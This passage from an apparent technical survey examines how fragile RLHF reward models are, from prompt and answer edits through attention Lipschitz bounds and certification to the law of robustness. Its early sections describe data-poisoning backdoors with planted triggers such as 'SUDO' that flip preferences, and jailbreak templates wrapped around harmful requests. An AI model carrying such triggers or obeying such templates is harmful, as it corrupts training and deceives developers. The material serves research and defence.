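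A small amount of training data can create a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added examples in which the version with bold text or a list always won. Adding enough bold examples to make up 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold to 88%, and the same proportion of list examples raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. That proportion is about 500 comparisons at most, which one annotator with strong views on layout could supply unintentionally.

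### Planted triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data can use the same mechanism deliberately. Shen and colleagues put a trigger, either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!", into 1% of the training examples and labelled the answers containing it as preferred. On average, the trigger then made the trained models choose the attacker's answer in 85% to 90% of test cases. Accuracy on clean examples fell by at most about 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the attack.

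*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests a poisoned model that had 10% of its training examples corrupted. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt, with no search for an effective edit, flipped 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs the model had ranked correctly and 96.9% of the TruthfulQA pairs. Yet this model had the lowest flip rates of the four models under paraphrasing and appended phrases. A reward model can do comparatively well on tests with ordinary edits and still contain a trigger that reverses nearly all of its correct preferences on some datasets.

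The practical risk from such attacks depends on where a reward model comes from. Shen and colleagues thought them unlikely against institutions that select and guard their own training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a different risk, that developers might unknowingly download a poisoned reward model from a public repository.

### Edits to the prompt alone

A reward model should rank the same two answers in the same order however a user phrases the request. There is much less evidence on reworded requests than on edited answers. Only eight of the 28 edits in reWordBench change the prompt alone, and none of the eight resembles ordinary rewording.

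Two of them paste the preferred answer into the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. With the pasted text before the question, accuracy fell by between 3 and 43 points, with the worst-affected model dropping from 87% to 44%. With the text after the question, the largest fall was 29 points. Some of this may be reasonable behaviour, since telling the model to ignore "Dolphin and shark" could suggest that the user does not want that answer.

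Two more tests encode the prompt by shifting every letter along the alphabet, by 13 places or by 2, and explain the cipher. Under the 13-place shift, the three generative models kept accuracies of 77% to 86%, while six of the seven scalar models fell to between 60% and 68%. The other scalar model fell to 28%, and to 19% under the 2-place shift. These tests measure the ability to decode a cipher as well as robustness. A model that couldn't read the prompt might still do better than chance, because the answers alone often suggest which is better.

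The last four are jailbreak templates, long passages meant to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. Wu and colleagues put them around such requests, for which the preferred answer is a refusal. One template cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter generative model from 91% to 8%, but Skywork's generative model of the same size stayed at 89%. A different template made seven of the ten models more accurate. Generative models may be especially vulnerable to these templates because they process the template alongside their own instructions and might follow it. They would then be failing to separate the text being judged from the instructions for judging it, which is a different problem from sensitivity to wording.

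Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested smaller prompt edits on 26 reward models: quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random link and typos. They compared these with five changes to the answers: synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with longer, formatted text. They measured each model's confidence as the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, then divided the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the losses across pairs.

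On ordinary chat questions, 15 of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one prompt edit, and 22 did under at least one change to the answers. Of the 130 combinations of model and prompt edit, 41 showed a significant loss, where chance alone would produce six or seven. Links, usernames and typos caused nearly all of these losses. The largest effect of any prompt edit was 0.53, compared with 0.91 for Markdown formatting of the answers. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models.

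A model can lose confidence without flipping its preference. If the probability it assigns to the preferred answer falls from 95% to 85%, the ranking stays the same. The comparison with reWordBench suggests this happens often. In tests by Zang and colleagues, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model lost significant confidence when a username or link followed the prompt. In reWordBench, where such strings followed both the prompt and the answers, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

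The three generative models in *Reward Auditor* did fairly well on the prompt edits. A link significantly lowered one model's confidence and a username significantly lowered another's, but quotation marks and typos had no significant effect on any of them. They were instructed to disregard style, formatting, language and length, but all three still lost confidence when the answers were in another language, and two did when the answers used Markdown. The method needs a numerical score, so it provides little evidence about judges that give only a verdict.

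*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary rewording. Zhou and Li started with 1,097 tasks, had language models write four answers to each in different styles, and then wrote a prompt for each answer that would make it the most suitable of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt comes in three wordings, and a reward model counts as consistent only if it ranks the four answers the same way for all three.

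Zhou and Li tested 24 models. Scalar models tended to be both accurate and consistent, while generative models showed more of a trade-off between the two. The consistency measure is strict, because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and swapping two nearly equal answers counts as a failure. However, a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent and would choose the most suitable answer 25% of the time, since each of the four answers is the right choice for one prompt. The best model chose the most suitable answer only 49% of the time, so a high consistency score could partly reflect insensitivity to what the user asked for.

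A generative model's accuracy on the test also depends heavily on the scoring method. Zhou and Li obtained scores from the same 7-billion-parameter language model in four ways, and its accuracy on pairs ranged from 44% to 67%. The lowest figure came from grading each answer separately. It is below chance probably because the measure counts ties as errors, and a judge that gives whole-number grades will produce many ties.

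### Whether the human ranking really stayed the same

The main objection to all these results is that some edits change an answer's style or meaning, which might justify a change in the model's ranking. Wu and colleagues reply that both answers get the same edit and only the ranking counts.

This reply works well for quotation marks and extra spaces but less well for edits whose effects depend on the text. Wu and colleagues give an example in which converting the answers to speech and back changes the preferred one from "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark". The other answer, a full sentence listing sharks, whales and dolphins, ends up with only a misspelling. A single error can make a short answer lose its meaning when a longer one would still be clear. Paraphrasing can also remove what made an answer better, such as an elegant phrase or a carefully qualified claim.

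The reply doesn't apply to edits that treat the two answers differently, such as opposite comments in code or a warning on one answer and an endorsement on the other. For these edits, the argument that a flip is an error depends on the content of the answers. Correct code is still correct when a comment calls it bad, and few programmers would choose broken code because its comments praise it. The argument is weaker for warnings, which could change a reader's ranking.

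Another risk with the paraphrasing attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is that it changes the meaning of the text. Its rewrites accumulate over as many as 15 rounds, and after each round the algorithm checks whether the ranking has flipped but not whether the meaning has stayed the same. Later flips are the most likely to involve a real change of meaning, because those pairs have been rewritten the most.

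Having people rank the edited pairs again would directly test whether the edits changed human preferences. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of their machine-written edits, and they acknowledge that nothing strictly guarantees equivalence. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model by 16 percentage points. For changes in human preference to account for that whole drop, people would have to reverse their ranking on at least 16% of the pairs. If the edits instead left people indifferent, and the model then guessed, about 32% of the pairs would have to become ties. Careless paraphrasing could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

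The objection is weakest for the look-alike characters and the swapped maths layouts. The first edit leaves the text looking the same to a reader, and the second leaves every calculation and result unchanged. The same model still lost 32 points on the first and 23 on the second.

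## How reward models differ from image classifiers

Researchers worked out most of the theory of adversarial examples on image classifiers, where it is rarely in doubt that a small change preserves what the input shows. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel becomes very slightly brighter, but whether a paraphrase keeps a text's meaning can be disputed. Reward models also differ from image classifiers in much more than the type of input. Several of these differences make reward models harder to protect, though some help.

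### Distance between two texts

An image is a fixed grid of numbers, and an attacker can change any of them by any small amount. Researchers have standard ways to measure the size of the change, such as the largest change to a single pixel or the straight-line distance between the original and altered grids. A low enough limit keeps the change too faint to see. Text has no equivalent of a faint change, because a token either stays the same or becomes another token. Researchers therefore have to define a small change to text by how few tokens change, how close the embeddings of the two texts are, or whether the two texts mean the same thing.

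The sentences "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", an example from *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), contradict each other. But the second adds only two words, and text encoders (networks that turn a whole text into one list of numbers) give the two sentences very similar embeddings. "I attend school" keeps the original meaning and is also two word edits away from "I go to school", with one word replaced and one deleted. Counted in characters, the paraphrase is 6 edits away and the negation 7, so counting edits hardly separates a harmless change from one that reverses the meaning.

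Embeddings don't reliably separate paraphrases from sentences with a different meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about polar bear DNA with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with a sentence that had a different meaning. Most of the general-purpose embeddings failed to place the paraphrase much closer to the original than the other sentence.

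Texts also vary in length. Inserting "do not" before "go to school" moves those three words two places along, so a position-by-position comparison matches "go" with "do" and "school" with "go", and leaves the last two words unmatched. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give this as one reason why methods from image research don't carry over directly. They instead use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It has all the formal properties of a distance, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* points out, so one can define a Lipschitz constant with it, but it doesn't take meaning into account.

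Because text is discrete, a tester can sometimes check every permitted edit. If each word in a 20-word answer has five synonyms and an attacker may swap at most two words, there are 4,850 variants, few enough to score them all. Under the same rules, a 200-word answer has nearly half a million. An image has far too many possible variants to check them all.

A small safe radius always covers some real changes to an image, but it may cover none to a text, because even the smallest possible edit can be a large step. For example, a safe radius of 0.1 in embedding distance gives no protection against synonym swaps if the nearest synonym is 0.5 away.

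### A score with no fixed scale

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, whereas a reward model outputs a score with no upper or lower limit and no meaningful zero. The lack of a meaningful zero makes reward models more tolerant of changes in their outputs, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ranking.

Because reward model scores have no fixed limits, an error in one answer's score can change how training treats other answers. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each score. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, so training reinforces the best two. If an irrelevant phrase in the worst answer raises its score from 1 to 9, the average rises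 to 4.5, and training now discourages the other three, although their scores and order haven't changed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges this problem, but its method does not address it. By contrast, an image classifier that mislabels one picture can still label the next one correctly.

### How often people disagree

Most people would give the same label to a photograph of a dog, but they often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers.

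People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, but the researchers thought the "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent to use for testing models.

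The rate at which judgements agree gives a rough estimate of label noise. If a person picks their usual favourite in every pair with probability q, independently each time, two of their judgements on the same pair match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. Agreement of 68% would therefore mean that one label in five goes against the person's own usual preference, or more if some pairs are harder than others. The same formula gives at least 11% noise for 80% agreement between different people.

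*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that some of this disagreement reflects real differences in values rather than error, and that developers lose these differences when they merge everyone's labels into one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences remained ill-defined or far from universal even when annotators followed a structured procedure. An ordinary reward model can't predict these differences because it receives only the prompt and the answer, with no information about who is judging. They therefore count towards the noise level, just as careless labelling does.

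Label noise can reduce robustness whether or not the model memorises it. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, a model that doesn't memorise individual labels should learn a modest score gap. The gap that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, compared with about 4.6 for a 99 to 1 split. With the same Lipschitz constant, the safe radius for the 80 to 20 pair would be less than a third as large.

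A reward model that memorises its training labels may have to change its reward sharply between similar inputs. Suppose two nearly identical comparisons have opposite labels, and the model fits them with reward gaps of 1 and −1. If each input in one comparison is 0.1 from its counterpart in the other, the gap can change by at most 2 × L × 0.1, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, so L must be at least 10. The law of robustness concerns this kind of fitting.

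In image classification, nearly every change of label is a mistake, but some reward model flips are less serious because human preferences are noisy. People who called an answer "slightly better" changed their minds about 41% of the time, so a reward model that flips on such a pair does little worse than they do. A flip rate that counts close calls the same as clear preferences can therefore exaggerate the harm.

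Language models are more consistent annotators than humans. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This lowers the measured label noise, but some of the agreement may come from shared biases, such as favoring bold text, which a reward model then learns as if they reflected quality.

### Few comparisons, many parameters

A reward model is as large as the language model it is built on, but it trains on relatively few comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the smallest reward model had 1 billion parameters and trained on as few as 116,000 comparisons, or about 8,600 parameters per comparison. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters and trains on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, or about 20 parameters per photograph.

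If a shortage of parameters causes brittleness, reward models have an advantage over image classifiers because they have more parameters. But a model with so many parameters can also fit its training comparisons in many ways, some smooth and some not, and the comparisons do little to determine which fit it learns. Bukharin and colleagues attribute failures on unfamiliar answers to a shortage of preference data, since a limited set of human judgements can't cover everything a policy might write.

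A reward model also inherits much of its sensitivity to small edits from the pretrained language model it is built on. Its score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. A small edit can change the score by at most the length of the weight vector times the size of the change in the features, and pretraining has largely formed those features before training on comparisons begins. This helps when the language model has learned that "color" and "colour" are interchangeable. But the features also record layout and spelling, which a language model needs to track to predict the next word, even where they shouldn't affect a preference. A modest number of comparisons may not teach the output layer to ignore them.

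### The policy as attacker

In image research, the attacker is usually an outsider who starts with a correctly classified picture and may change it only slightly. When the policy acts as the adversary, as in Gleave's argument, it doesn't have to stay close to any existing answer. A guarantee that covers small edits to one answer therefore doesn't prevent the policy from finding a quite different answer that the reward model overrates.

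The policy is also a weaker attacker in one respect. Strong attacks on image classifiers calculate the direction in which the output changes fastest. In ordinary preference training, the policy gets only the reward model's scores and has to learn by trial and error.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether small edits can produce bad answers with high scores. They used two older attacks on text classifiers, one that swaps in synonyms and one that changes the writing style, and made 50 attempts per prompt with each. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the altered answer above an ordinary one while a stronger reference model ranked it below. The synonym attack succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts and the style attack on none.

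Some of those successes may be luck, since the ranking of two similar answers can easily flip. Neither attack ever passed a stricter test, which required the altered answer to score above average while the reference model rated it among the very worst. This is unsurprising, because swapping a few synonyms usually leaves an answer about as good as before. Small edits can flip a close ranking, but they seldom produce the terrible, high-scoring answers that make it dangerous to train a policy on a reward model.

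### How steep attention can be

Image classifiers traditionally use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across the picture and have a finite Lipschitz constant. Nearly all reward models use attention. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text, then applies a fixed linear map. The weight given to each vector increases with the dot product between its token and the token being replaced.

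Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. This holds even when each token is a single number. If three tokens are at −10, 0 and 10, every dot product with the middle token is 0, so the weights are equal and the output for that token is the average, 0. If the middle token then moves slightly above 0, weight shifts from −10 towards 10, and the output rises by about 67 times as much as the token moved. (The rate is the variance of the three numbers plus a third, if the scaling constant in the dot product is 1.) With the outer tokens at −100 and 100, the rate is about 6,667, and it grows without limit as they move further apart.

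Real transformers rescale the token vectors before each attention layer, which keeps them within a bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens of length at most R the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here A is the matrix used in the dot products, V is the matrix applied to the averaged tokens, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For fixed weights and a fixed R, the bound grows with the square root of n, so it about doubles when the text is four times as long. They also proved that some inputs reach this rate of growth at any realistic length. This growth can occur when a large share of the tokens put most of their weight on the same token, because moving that token then moves many outputs.

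Steepness tends to grow more slowly on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues measured the attention layers of the language models BERT and GPT-2 on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. Steepness grew roughly with the fourth root of length, so a text four times as long made the layers about 1.4 times as steep. On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grew with the square root of length. The exception was the pretrained version of GPT-2, where steepness could grow faster than the square root. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the token vectors in that model also seemed to get longer as the text did, so R wasn't fixed.

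The passages had at most 100 tokens, while a reward model may read thousands. The measurements also cover only single layers. A reward model stacks dozens, and the input that is worst for one layer is rarely worst for the next. Longer answers may well make reward models more brittle, but these results don't show how often a small change would flip a model's preference. Some image classifiers also use attention, but they typically divide every picture into the same number of patches, so their input length doesn't vary.

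In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) defined word sensitivity as the largest relative change in a layer's output when one token's vector changes by no more than its own length. They compared the word sensitivity of an attention layer with that of a fully connected layer, both with random weights. A fully connected layer multiplies the numbers representing the whole text by one large matrix.

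The fully connected layer's word sensitivity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens, because each token is a smaller part of a longer input. In a text 100 times as long, changing one word has about a tenth of the effect. The attention layer's sensitivity doesn't shrink this way. However long the text is, the changed token can be given a new vector that makes a fixed share of the other tokens put nearly all their attention weight on it.

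The theorem requires the text length to grow more slowly than the size of the embeddings, and it doesn't specify the constants, so it gives no maximum length for a particular model. The disruptive vector also needn't correspond to any real word, so an attacker who has to choose from a vocabulary may find nothing as effective.

### Why some sensitivity is wanted

Bombari and Mondelli treat high word sensitivity as a strength. They asked the chat model Llama 2 to answer "Yes" if a film review was positive and "No" otherwise. Given a negative review, the model correctly answered "No". When they changed "positive" to "negative" in the instruction, it correctly answered "Yes". A reward model scoring those two answers would also need to reverse its ranking when that word changed. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a model built on the random fully connected layer can't learn to distinguish long texts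 that differ in only one word, whereas one built on the attention layer can.

The need to score similar texts differently puts a lower limit on L, the maximum change in score per unit of embedding distance. Suppose "this drug is safe for children" deserves a score of 2 and "this drug is not safe for children" deserves −2. If their embeddings are 0.1 apart, L must be at least 40. If a developer forced L down to 5, the scores would be at most 0.5 apart, and the reward model could barely distinguish a true medical claim from a dangerous one.

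A reward model's score should barely change when a synonym replaces a word but change sharply when "not" is added, even if the two edits are equally small by every available measure. Image classifiers face less of this conflict because no faint change to the pixels turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. In principle, a classifier's output can stay constant under small changes to any photograph and still be correct. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore the wrong target for a reward model unless the distance between inputs reflects their difference in meaning.

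Attention makes high sensitivity possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network for sequences) on strings of zeros and ones with random labels. Even when both fitted the data perfectly, changing a single digit changed the transformers' output less often, on average, than the LSTMs'. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but only with rare parameter settings. On long inputs, a tiny change to those settings usually makes the function much less sensitive, so training seldom finds them.

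Too little sensitivity can also be a failure. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on noisy inputs settled on a function simpler than the correct one. They learned the correct function only when the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity and set its strength within a narrow range. The reward models that Shen and colleagues tested may have had the same kind of fault, since they could barely identify which of two similar prompts an answer belonged to.

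These experiments measure average sensitivity, mostly on artificial tasks. A model that is insensitive to most input changes can still change its output sharply in response to a few, and those few are enough for an attack.

### Certified guarantees for text

A certificate proves that no edit within some limit can change a classifier's decision, whereas a test can show only that particular attacks fail. Certificates now exist for very large image classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, using neither convolutions nor ordinary attention. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier networks of this type.

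For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify convolutional classifiers against character edits. Their method, LipsLev, multiplies together bounds for each layer to get an upper limit G on how much one edit can change the margin between two classes. If the margin is m, the decision stays the same under any m/G edits or fewer, rounded down. On a collection of news articles, the classifier was correct and provably stable under any single character edit for 38.80% of the articles, and under any two edits for 13.93%. A common typo such as "teh" for "the" counts as two edits.

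Earlier methods can verify transformers only against limited edits such as synonym swaps. They compute the range of values each input number could take and track those ranges through the network. If any character can change to any other at any position, the ranges include every text of the same length, and no classifier gives all of those texts the same label.

Another technique, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. In a simple version, each copy hides 90% of the words. Suppose 95% of the copies are assigned to one class, and an attacker then replaces five words. A copy's classification can change only if at least one of those words is visible in it, which happens in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of copies. The leading class keeps at least 54% of the vote, so the decision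 can't change. With six replacements, its share could drop to 48%, so the guarantee covers at most five. In practice, the vote shares are estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

*CluCERT* (2025) refines this idea by replacing hidden words with similar ones, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applied smoothing to a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests and certified it against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. This is a small number, but the researchers estimated that people would change their own verdict after only a few more replacements, because a few words can make a harmful request harmless.

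In the example with hidden words, the guarantee means that the vote can't change even if one of the five replaced words turns "safe" into "unsafe". A certificate based on the number of replaced words covers edits that reverse the meaning as well as edits that preserve it, so a large certified radius may be evidence that a classifier misses negations.

Lipschitz-constrained transformers are still far from providing useful guarantees. Kim and colleagues proposed an attention layer that uses distances instead of dot products and has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed text length. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights of whole transformers throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for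 an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, the safe radius for a score gap of 1 would be only about 10⁻²⁶⁴.

The bound of 10^264 mostly reflects how it is calculated. Worst cases are multiplied layer by layer, so 264 successive components with a bound of 10 each would give the same figure. The network may be far smoother than the provable bound suggests, since its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

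No one appears to have published a proof that a reward model's rankings hold under small edits to its input. Theoretical work tends to assume smoothness instead. For example, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) assumes that reward models are Lipschitz on bounded inputs, which is reasonable but doesn't usefully limit the Lipschitz constant. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that score images of a task in progress. It adds a training penalty when the reward changes much faster or much slower than the scene, which encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

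*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to providing a certificate, but it covers changes to the reward model's weights rather than its input. The method assumes the final layer's weights are slightly wrong and calculates how far they would have to move before an answer's advantage, its score minus the group's average, changed sign. That distance is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. If an answer scores 0.6 above average and its features are 3 away from the average, no change to the final weights of length less than 0.2 can reverse the sign.

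The researchers also added random noise to the input embeddings. Scores for answers with a larger certified distance tended to keep their sign, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The certificate may therefore help identify fragile scores, although it does not guarantee that a score will withstand typos or paraphrases.

Randomised smoothing could probably be adapted to reward models, since ranking two answers is binary classification. A developer could hide random words in both answers, have the model rank many of these altered pairs, and take the majority verdict. Each comparison would then need many times more computation, and the guarantee would cover the majority verdict rather than the score that reinforcement learning needs.

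### Image classifiers and reward models compared

| | Image classifier | Reward model | Consequence for reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Fixed grid of continuous values | Discrete tokens, varying length | No agreed distance, but testers can sometimes try every edit |
| Output | One of a fixed list of classes | Unbounded score, compared within a prompt | Shared shifts are harmless, but one extreme score can affect other answers |
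| Labels | Mostly agreed | Often disputed, even by the same person | Smaller gaps or steeper fits, but some flips matter less |
| Parameters per training example | About 20 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Often thousands | Ample capacity, but little data to determine how the model uses it |
| Typical attacker | Outsider limited to faint changes | Often the policy, free to write anything | A safe radius around one answer gives little protection |
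| Architecture | Convolutions, or attention over a fixed number of patches | Attention over texts of any length | Worst-case steepness can grow with length |
| Tiny changes that should alter the output | Almost none | Common, such as adding "not" | The model can't be flat in every direction |
| Certificates for input changes | Available at 1 to 2 billion parameters | Apparently none | Evidence of robustness comes from tests alone |

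## The law of robustness: why smooth fitting needs many parameters

The hope that larger models will be less brittle rests largely on one theorem. A family of functions with n adjustable parameters can usually pass through n data points, so classical theory gives little reason to use many more. But Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if the data are noisy and each input has d coordinates, a smooth fit requires about nd parameters, d times as many as a fit that need not be smooth.

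### The theorem and its assumptions

The training data consist of n independent examples, each with an input x of length about 1 and a label y between −1 and 1. The model comes from a family of functions with p parameters. Suppose its mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the noise level and ε is positive. Then, with high probability over the draw of the data, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

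L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every function in the family at once, so no training algorithm can avoid it by choosing cleverly among them.

If C and ε/σ are ignored, a model with 10,000 parameters that fits 10,000 examples with 100 coordinates each must have an L of at least 10. The bound falls to 3.2 with 100,000 parameters and to 1 with a million. With an L of 10, the output can change from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.2, whereas two unrelated inputs are typically about 1.4 apart.

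The noise level σ² has to be positive, because otherwise the labels could follow a smooth rule that a small model captures perfectly. It is defined as the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose the true label is always −1 or 1 and annotators flip one label in ten at random. The best possible prediction is then 0.8 times the true label, and its mean squared error is 0.36. A model with a training error of 0.20 has ε = 0.16, and it must have learned some of the flips to reach that error. The theorem does not apply to a model that stops training at an error of 0.36. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping might therefore avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments on adversarially trained networks in which early stopping helped.

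The law also requires that the parameters' magnitude grow at most polynomially with n and d, and that a small change in the parameters cause a proportionally small change in the output. Neural networks with bounded weights meet both conditions on bounded inputs.

The remaining assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. For any function f with Lipschitz constant L and any t ≥ 0, it requires

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

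where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 1, the function is within 0.2 of its average on all but about four inputs in a billion. With L = 10 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information. In high dimensions, then, a smooth function is almost constant on nearly all of the data. Isoperimetry holds for suitably scaled Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, provided there are not too many components for the amount of data. This helps with realistic data, where a smooth function may take one value on a cluster of cats and another on a cluster of dogs.

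### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Bubeck and Sellke start the proof by working out how likely a single function, fixed before anyone sees the data, is to fit that data. They first give a simplified version in which each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the function must match every label.

The function's average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. Say that label is 1. To match an example with that label, the function has to be at least 1 above its average, and isoperimetry makes the probability of this at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n examples have the label 1, and they are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Leaving out constants, the function fits everything with probability at most

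exp(−nd/L²).

For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that is e^(−250,000) when L = 2 and e^(−10,000) when L = 10. The second exponent is fairly close to the one for guessing 10,000 coin flips correctly, which has a probability of about e^(−6,900). So once L reaches the square root of d, requiring smoothness barely makes fitting harder, and fitting takes roughly n parameters, as in the classical count. Keeping L near 1 takes roughly d times as many.

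Now consider a family of N functions, all with Lipschitz constants of at most L. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their individual chances:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². So a family is likely to contain a fit only if L is at least about √(nd/log N).

Real models don't match every label exactly, so the full proof allows approximate fits. Each label is y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for that input and z is noise. Expanding the squared error shows that, with high probability over the data, a model f can get ε below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise, meaning that the average of f(x)·z over the training examples is at least ε/4. But a smooth f typically departs from its average by only about L/√d, and the noise has mean zero, so this correlation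 is usually about L/√(nd) over n examples. The chance that it reaches ε/4 is again exponentially small in nd/L², now with a factor of ε² in the exponent.

A neural network's weights can vary continuously, so the family of functions it can represent is infinite and the union bound doesn't apply directly. Bubeck and Sellke lay a grid over the parameter space so that every function in the family is within ε/8 of one on the grid. If the parameter space has diameter W, and moving the parameters by one unit changes the output by at most J, the grid needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p points, where p is the number of parameters. The logarithm of this bound is p log(1 + 60WJ/ε), which is how the number of parameters enters the law.

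The same step shows which parameters count. A weight that a convolutional network reuses across the picture counts once. If only s of the parameters are nonzero, s replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid the law, because it weakens the bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. For a network with D layers, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which, taken literally, would favour deep networks over wide ones. But the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays moderate.

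The law needs some limit on the parameters, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a large collection of functions. Bubeck and Sellke give a less artificial counterexample, a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter whose size has no useful bound. For n up to 2^d/100, the network fits at least three quarters of n random labels with an L of order d^1.5, which doesn't grow with n.

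### A construction that matches the bound

A simple construction nearly reaches the lower bound. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, as long as n grows only polynomially with d. Bubeck and Sellke put a smooth bump on each training input, with a height equal to its label. If each bump falls linearly to zero within a distance of 1/2, for example, the bumps don't overlap and L is at most 2. The function matches every label exactly. It stores d coordinates and one label per example, so it has n(d + 1) parameters.

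In a variant for smaller models, a model with p parameters projects the inputs onto p/n dimensions and stores only that many coordinates per example. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be steeper by the inverse factor, which gives an L of order √(nd/p). For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions and 100,000 parameters, the model stores 10 coordinates per example and L grows about 3.2-fold, as the law predicts. The projection works only if p/n is at least of order log n.

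The bump function is effectively a lookup table. It predicts 0 for almost every new input, because almost every new input is far from all the training inputs. The construction proves that a smooth fit exists at this size, but such a fit can still be useless for prediction.

### What the law predicts for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their result with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Those experiments measured the robust accuracy of networks of different sizes, meaning the share of test images each network still classified correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

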